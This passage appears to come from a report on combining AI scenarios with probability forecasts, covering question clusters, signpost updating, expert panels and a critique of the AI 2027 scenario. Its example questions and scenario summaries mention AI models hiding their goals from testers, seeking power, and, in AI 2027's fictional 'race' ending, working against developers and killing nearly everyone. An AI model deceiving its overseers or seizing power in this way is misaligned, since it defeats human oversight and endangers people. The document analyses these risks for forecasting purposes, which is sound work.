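A team that retires a scenario is ranking it below the ones it keeps, so it should publish its reasons and the evidence that would bring the scenario back. This matters most for fast scenarios. In its outlook for "Slow Burn", the office warns that slower progress could make institutions more likely to be surprised by a sudden breakthrough. After two quiet years, a department would be tempted to drop "Take-Off", its only fast scenario, and spend the money elsewhere, which would leave it more exposed to such a surprise.

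## Can scenarios be combined with probability forecasts?

Planners can combine scenarios with probability forecasts in several ways. They can forecast the early signs of each scenario, look for the events that would most change a long-term forecast, assign probabilities to the scenarios themselves, or support one detailed story with explicit forecasts. Forecasters do best on narrow questions about the next year or so, and scenario writers can explain why the answers matter. For example, a department tempted to drop "Take-Off" after two quiet years could first ask forecasters whether the events leading to it are becoming more likely.

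### Question clusters

In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) proposed writing a cluster of short-term questions for each scenario and forecasting those instead of the scenario as a whole. They proposed this because even the best forecasters do little better than guessing about events three to five years away, a range that now includes 2030. Each question has to pass a "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will China threaten American interests?" fails the test because people disagree about what counts as a threat.

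Their example used four RAND scenarios for China in 2050. For "Triumphant China", they suggested asking whether China would control the disputed island of Itu Aba at the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its global television network would have more weekly viewers in Africa than Voice of America. If the forecasts for all of these rose together, American officials could rethink their strategy before any of the events happened.

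China didn't take the island in 2020, and its economy grew by about 5% in 2023. Neither result is much evidence about 2050, because growth above 10% was very unlikely even if China was on its way to triumph. A good question needs a reasonable chance of an answer that would change someone's mind.

A cluster of questions for the British "Take-Off" scenario might look like this. Each question has a deadline of 31 December 2027. The percentages are invented, and compare a world heading for "Take-Off" with one heading for "Augmented Growth", where AI is mostly secure and countries cooperate.

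| Question | Chance of "yes" if heading for "Take-Off" | Chance of "yes" if heading for "Augmented Growth" |
|---|---|---|
| Will Britain and the United States adopt the same legal safety standard for leading AI models? | 5% | 40% |
| Will a leading developer confirm that a model hid its goals from testers for at least a month? | 30% | 10% |
| Will a leading developer release a model after reporting that it skipped a test its own policy required? | 25% | 5% |
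| Will the UK's AI Security Institute report that it got a leading American model only after its release? | 50% | 15% |

The first question is included because a "yes" would count against "Take-Off". Scoblic and Tetlock point out that people who have imagined a scenario tend to see signs of it everywhere, so a cluster needs questions that could prove them wrong. The last question could have asked whether an American agency secretly had the model months before Britain did. That question would pass the clairvoyance test, but nobody could score the forecasts if the agency kept the secret.

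In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman turn this idea into a procedure for RAND and Metaculus. Planners break each scenario into the forces driving it, look for observable signals of those forces, and turn the signals into forecasting questions. They then use the forecasts to update the scenarios, and reconsider a scenario when an answer contradicts one of its main assumptions. The briefings follow the government's planning calendar, which is sensible because forecasts that arrive after a budget is set can't influence it.

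### Updating without agreed starting odds

Two officials can use the same signpost even if they disagree about which scenario is more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that a signpost has a 60% chance of appearing if AI progress continues and a 10% chance if it slows. If the signpost appears, each official multiplies their own odds of "continues" against "slows" by 60 ÷ 10 = 6. If it hasn't appeared by the deadline, they multiply those odds by 40 ÷ 90, or about 0.44.

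| | First official | Second official |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 1 to 1 (50%) | 1 to 4 (20%) |
| After seeing the signpost | 6 to 1 (86%) | 3 to 2 (60%) |
| If the deadline passes without it | 4 to 9 (31%) | 1 to 9 (10%) |

After seeing the signpost, both officials think continued progress is more likely than not. A second, equally strong signpost would raise their probabilities to 97% and 90%, provided it was independent of the first within each scenario. But signposts often share a cause. For example, a developer that skips a test may also fail to notice that its model is hiding its goals, so multiplying the odds by six twice would count some of the evidence twice.

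The officials can also learn from a forecast before the deadline. If *p* is the probability that progress continues, and "slows" is the only alternative, then the chance of seeing the signpost is

*0.6p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.5p.*

The first official should therefore give the signpost a probability of 35%, and the second should give it 20%. If a group of good forecasters says 30%, that implies a *p* of 40%, even though nobody asked the group about the scenarios. If the group says 70%, no value of *p* fits, so either the 60% was too low or the officials have left out a scenario.

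The Government Office for Science could use this method without ranking its scenarios. It would publish how likely each signpost is in each scenario and let readers supply their own starting odds for the scenarios. Readers would still rely on the office's figures for the signposts, which are also judgements. But an official who thinks a 60% figure should be 40% can change it and see whether her conclusion changes.

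### Which events would change someone's mind?

Planners can easily fill a cluster with questions that seem important but teach them very little. In *Conditional Trees*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find more informative questions. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a population below 5,000, and then named earlier events that would greatly change that probability. A conditional tree sets out these events in order, with a new estimate of extinction risk at the end of each branch.

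The team turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, then about 20 minutes on each of 13 shortlisted questions. Eleven experts each answered a random selection from the shortlist. For every question, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened.

The team scored a question by how much of a person's uncertainty the answer would remove on average. For a probability *p*, the uncertainty is

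*−p × log p − (1 − p) × log(1 − p),*

which is highest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. The score is one minus the average uncertainty after the answer, divided by the uncertainty before it.

Suppose an official puts the risk of a catastrophe at 10%. One event has a 50% chance of happening, and her estimate would rise to 15% if it happened and fall to 5% if it didn't. Learning whether it happened would remove about 4.5% of her uncertainty on average. Another event would raise her estimate to 60%, but it has only a one-in-1,000 chance of happening, so learning whether it happened would remove only about 0.2% on average. She should spend her time watching for the first event.

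These were some of the average scores:

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems keep many people from their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system because it seeks power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people by accident, and the world's response doesn't reduce the risk | 6.3% | not asked |
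| By 2070, no AGI exists that is both capable and aligned | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The superforecasters initially put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average, and the experts at about 17%. The superforecasters mostly looked for evidence of real harm, while the experts learned more from questions about whether anyone had solved alignment. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a similar split, but this is weak confirmation because the same eight superforecasters took part in that project. A government that wants both groups to accept its warning signs should choose some from each group's list before anything happens. Otherwise, a failed alignment technique will alarm only people who are already worried.

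The method seems to produce better questions than forecasting sites do. The superforecasters rated the new questions about 2030 as nine times as informative, on average, as popular AI questions with the same deadline. They found questions about when AI would beat people at some game or produce a film almost useless for predicting extinction. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favors the new questions, since the people who wrote the popular ones weren't trying to predict extinction.

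The rankings within the new set are much less reliable, because one person could determine which question came top. One superforecaster thought there was only a 0.5% chance of AI shutting people out of ordinary life by 2030, but said that if it happened, his estimate of the chance of extinction would rise from 0.1% to 10%. This scenario therefore accounted for half of his 0.1% estimate (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%). For him the question removed 25% of the uncertainty, and its average would have been far lower without him. None of the differences between questions on the shortlist was statistically significant.

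Questions about 2030 also removed little of the experts' uncertainty about extinction, an average of 0.6%, compared with 5.9% for questions about 2050 and 2070. A minister can't wait until 2070 for a warning, so she would do better to end the tree with a nearer outcome than extinction. She could ask, for example, which events before 2028 would most change the probability that AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030.

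Building a tree may also change a forecaster's overall estimate. Seven of the superforecasters later estimated the risk for all 16 combinations of four events. By then, one had raised his overall estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 0.4%, and another from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues think news from the intervening months could explain this, but so could thinking through scenarios. Tetlock's foxes inflated their estimates in a similar exercise, so it would be wise to record a forecaster's overall estimate before she draws the tree.

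### How likely is "rapid progress"?

The institute has also asked about whole scenarios. In the summer of 2025, it gave its expert panel three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030:

- Slow progress: AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and resolve most customer complaints, but rarely solves hard scientific problems.
- Moderate progress: AI is somewhere between the other two descriptions.
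- Rapid progress: AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) drew on 339 experts. Their average answers were 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress.

The three descriptions don't cover every future, so the question asked which one panelists would choose as "best matching" the general level of AI progress. A world where AI stops improving counts as slow, and one where it becomes superintelligent counts as rapid, so every outcome fits one of the options and people can answer quickly.

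It also hides a lot. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) argued that the "slow" description was already very ambitious, and that making it the lowest option could push answers upwards. Connacher Murphy replied that the panelists understood what "best matching" meant, and that some even thought the slow scenario had already come true. Murphy is probably right that they understood, but people who understand a question can still be swayed by its options. A labour ministry also can't tell how much of the 28% is for a complete stall, which would require a different retraining policy from the one for eight-hour freelance jobs.

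A more basic problem was that *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, reported a predicted share of votes as a probability. It gave a 23% chance of rapid progress, but forecasters had been asked what percentage of the panel would choose each description in 2030. The institute asked for vote shares because it will be able to count the choices and reward accurate forecasters.

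Suppose one expert thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress, in which case 80% of the panel would choose "rapid". Otherwise, she thinks 10% would. She therefore expects a share of 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%. A colleague is certain that progress won't be rapid but expects 24% of the panel to choose "rapid" because they are easily impressed. The two experts give the same answer even though they disagree about the chance of rapid progress.

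After readers objected, the institute changed its report to describe the 23% as a share of panelists. Murphy still thought it was reasonable to treat the figure as the probability that reality would best match the scenario, as long as the institute made that clear. This would be a fair approximation if nearly all the panelists agreed in 2030 on which scenario was the best match. But they already disagree about what AI could do in 2025, so they may well disagree in 2030 too.

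In April and May 2026, a later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists directly for probabilities of how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, using a scale of technologies devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would be comparable to electricity, 24% to agriculture, and 11% to the rise of humans. Among people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. A numbered scale covers every outcome, so it avoids the gaps between the three descriptions, but a level number doesn't give enough detail to design a policy such as a retraining scheme.

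Scenarios can also do a different job in a forecast. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel estimated many of the risks separately for specific scenarios of AI progress. This is how climate scientists treat emissions and warming. Suppose experts put the risk of some disaster at 2% with slow progress, 4% with moderate progress and 12% with rapid progress (invented figures). A reader who gives the three scenarios 30%, 50% and 20% gets an overall risk of

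*0.3 × 2% + 0.5 × 4% + 0.2 × 12% = 5%.*

Another reader, who gives them 20%, 40% and 40%, gets 6.8%. The two readers can see that they disagree about the speed of AI, not its dangers. The risk given for each scenario still rests on the panel's judgement alone.

### AI 2027

In *AI 2027* (April 2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues wrote one detailed story and published separate forecasts to support it, rather than assigning probabilities to several scenarios. The forecasts covered computing power, the date when AI would match the best programmers, the speed of progress after that, the goals AI systems would develop, and the security of AI companies.

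They wrote the story in chronological order, starting with the first few months and repeatedly asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started again, several times. They also drew on about 25 role-play exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its research. By March 2027 it has AI that programs better than any person. That autumn, its researchers find evidence that their newest system is working against them, while a Chinese rival is only months behind.

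The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the company keeps going, the AI systems gain everyone's trust and a great deal of power, and in 2030 they kill nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company brings in outside experts and rebuilds its AI so that people can follow its reasoning. This leads to superintelligence that does what its developers want and is controlled by a small committee. The team wrote this ending second, to show a more hopeful outcome from the same starting point, and said it wasn't recommending the choices people make in it.

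#### Did the team predict AGI in 2027?

The title caused a lot of confusion. The team thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but this doesn't mean they thought AGI would probably arrive by the end of that year. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AGI arrives before 2027, 20% that it arrives in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, and 45% later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, and there is a 70% chance that 2027 will end without AGI.

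Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out. When he later moved it to around 2030, some people took this as an admission that the prediction of 2027 had failed. They were partly right, because he had become less confident in a fast timeline, but his median had moved by about two years, not the three between 2027 and 2030. A story with that title that ends in disaster will always look like a prediction of disaster in 2027, just as the label "business as usual" made RCP8.5 look like a forecast. The team could have avoided much of this confusion by putting its median dates beside the title.

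#### Criticisms and replies

A blogger who writes as titotal criticised the model behind the dates. One version assumed that each doubling of AI's time horizon would take 10% less time than the last, as the OECD later did for "Progress Accelerates". Under this assumption, the time horizon becomes infinite within a few years, on the same date whether AI can do one-minute or one-hour tasks today. The model could therefore give an early date almost regardless of how capable AI was, which is a serious fault in a model meant to be based on measurements.

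Eli Lifland, who had worked on the model, accepted some of the criticisms and corrected it, which moved its dates later. He still defended the idea that doublings would get faster. Someone who can run a project for a year needs few new skills to run one for two years, whereas going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks may require many. This is a reasonable argument for some acceleration, but it doesn't establish whether the right figure is 10%, 3% or zero.

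Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, objected to the disaster itself, arguing that the story gives the leading AI enormous powers of attack while everyone else's defences hardly improve. If AI can cure most diseases by 2029, people should also be much better at detecting and stopping an engineered virus. This objection applies to the "race" ending even if the dates are right, and it shows why the forecasts behind the story don't support all of it equally. The team's research on computing power is good evidence about computing power but weak evidence about whether an AI system could kill nearly everyone.

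#### How accurate was it?

The team graded its predictions for 2025 in early 2026 and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the story. In the story, AI that programs better than any person arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At the slower pace, it would take about 35 months (23 ÷ 0.65) and arrive in March 2028. Later estimates of the pace were higher, which would make the date earlier.

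This is an impressive result for such a specific story, particularly as most of the AI predictions that Todd checked were too slow and this one was too fast. But the team graded its own work, and a single figure for the pace mainly measures what is easy to count, so a story could score well by being right about benchmarks even if it was wrong about how governments react to them.

The grading also covers only the opening of the story, which was the easiest part to predict. The two endings share the same storyline until late 2027, so events in 2025 could not show which is more likely. Trusting the "race" ending because the team was roughly right about coding agents repeats the mistake of RCP8.5's defenders, who cited that scenario's close match with emissions up to 2020.

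### What the forecasts can't settle

A forecaster who is good at predicting benchmarks may be bad at predicting catastrophes, and it would take a long time to find out. Suppose one person says there is a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe each year and another says 5%. The chance of 20 years without one is 82% if the first is right and 36% if the second is, so 20 years without a catastrophe would favour the first person by only about 2.3 to 1. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opens the extinction question from the conditional trees study to the public. Forecasts on that question are even harder to check, because a "yes" would mean that fewer than 5,000 people were left.

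People's estimates of the chance of rare disasters also depend heavily on how the question is asked. Bouchard cites a 2023 survey by the institute in which the median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. The first estimate is 750,000 times the second. The institute's panel of experts may be more consistent.

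Forecasts of AI's abilities are easier to score, and so far they seem to have been too low. By May 2026, METR's record at 80% success had nearly reached the level that experts and superforecasters in the institute's spring survey expected by the end of the year, and had already passed the public's median forecast.

Asking more people may not help much, because they may err in the same direction. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts and superforecasters tend to expect similar levels of progress, even when their written reasons differ greatly. A department could correct for forecasters' excessive caution by giving more weight to its faster scenarios. It should keep checking whether the correction still works, since forecasters who have heard they were too cautious may overreact.

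Probabilities can also bring back the problem that unranked scenarios were meant to solve. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarised the panel's result on his blog as "only a 23% chance" that the world would closely mirror the rapid scenario. A busy official who reads "only" may stop planning for that scenario. If 23% were a true probability, however, it would justify any precaution that cost less than 23% of the loss it would prevent in that scenario. The institute could print this explanation beside the number.
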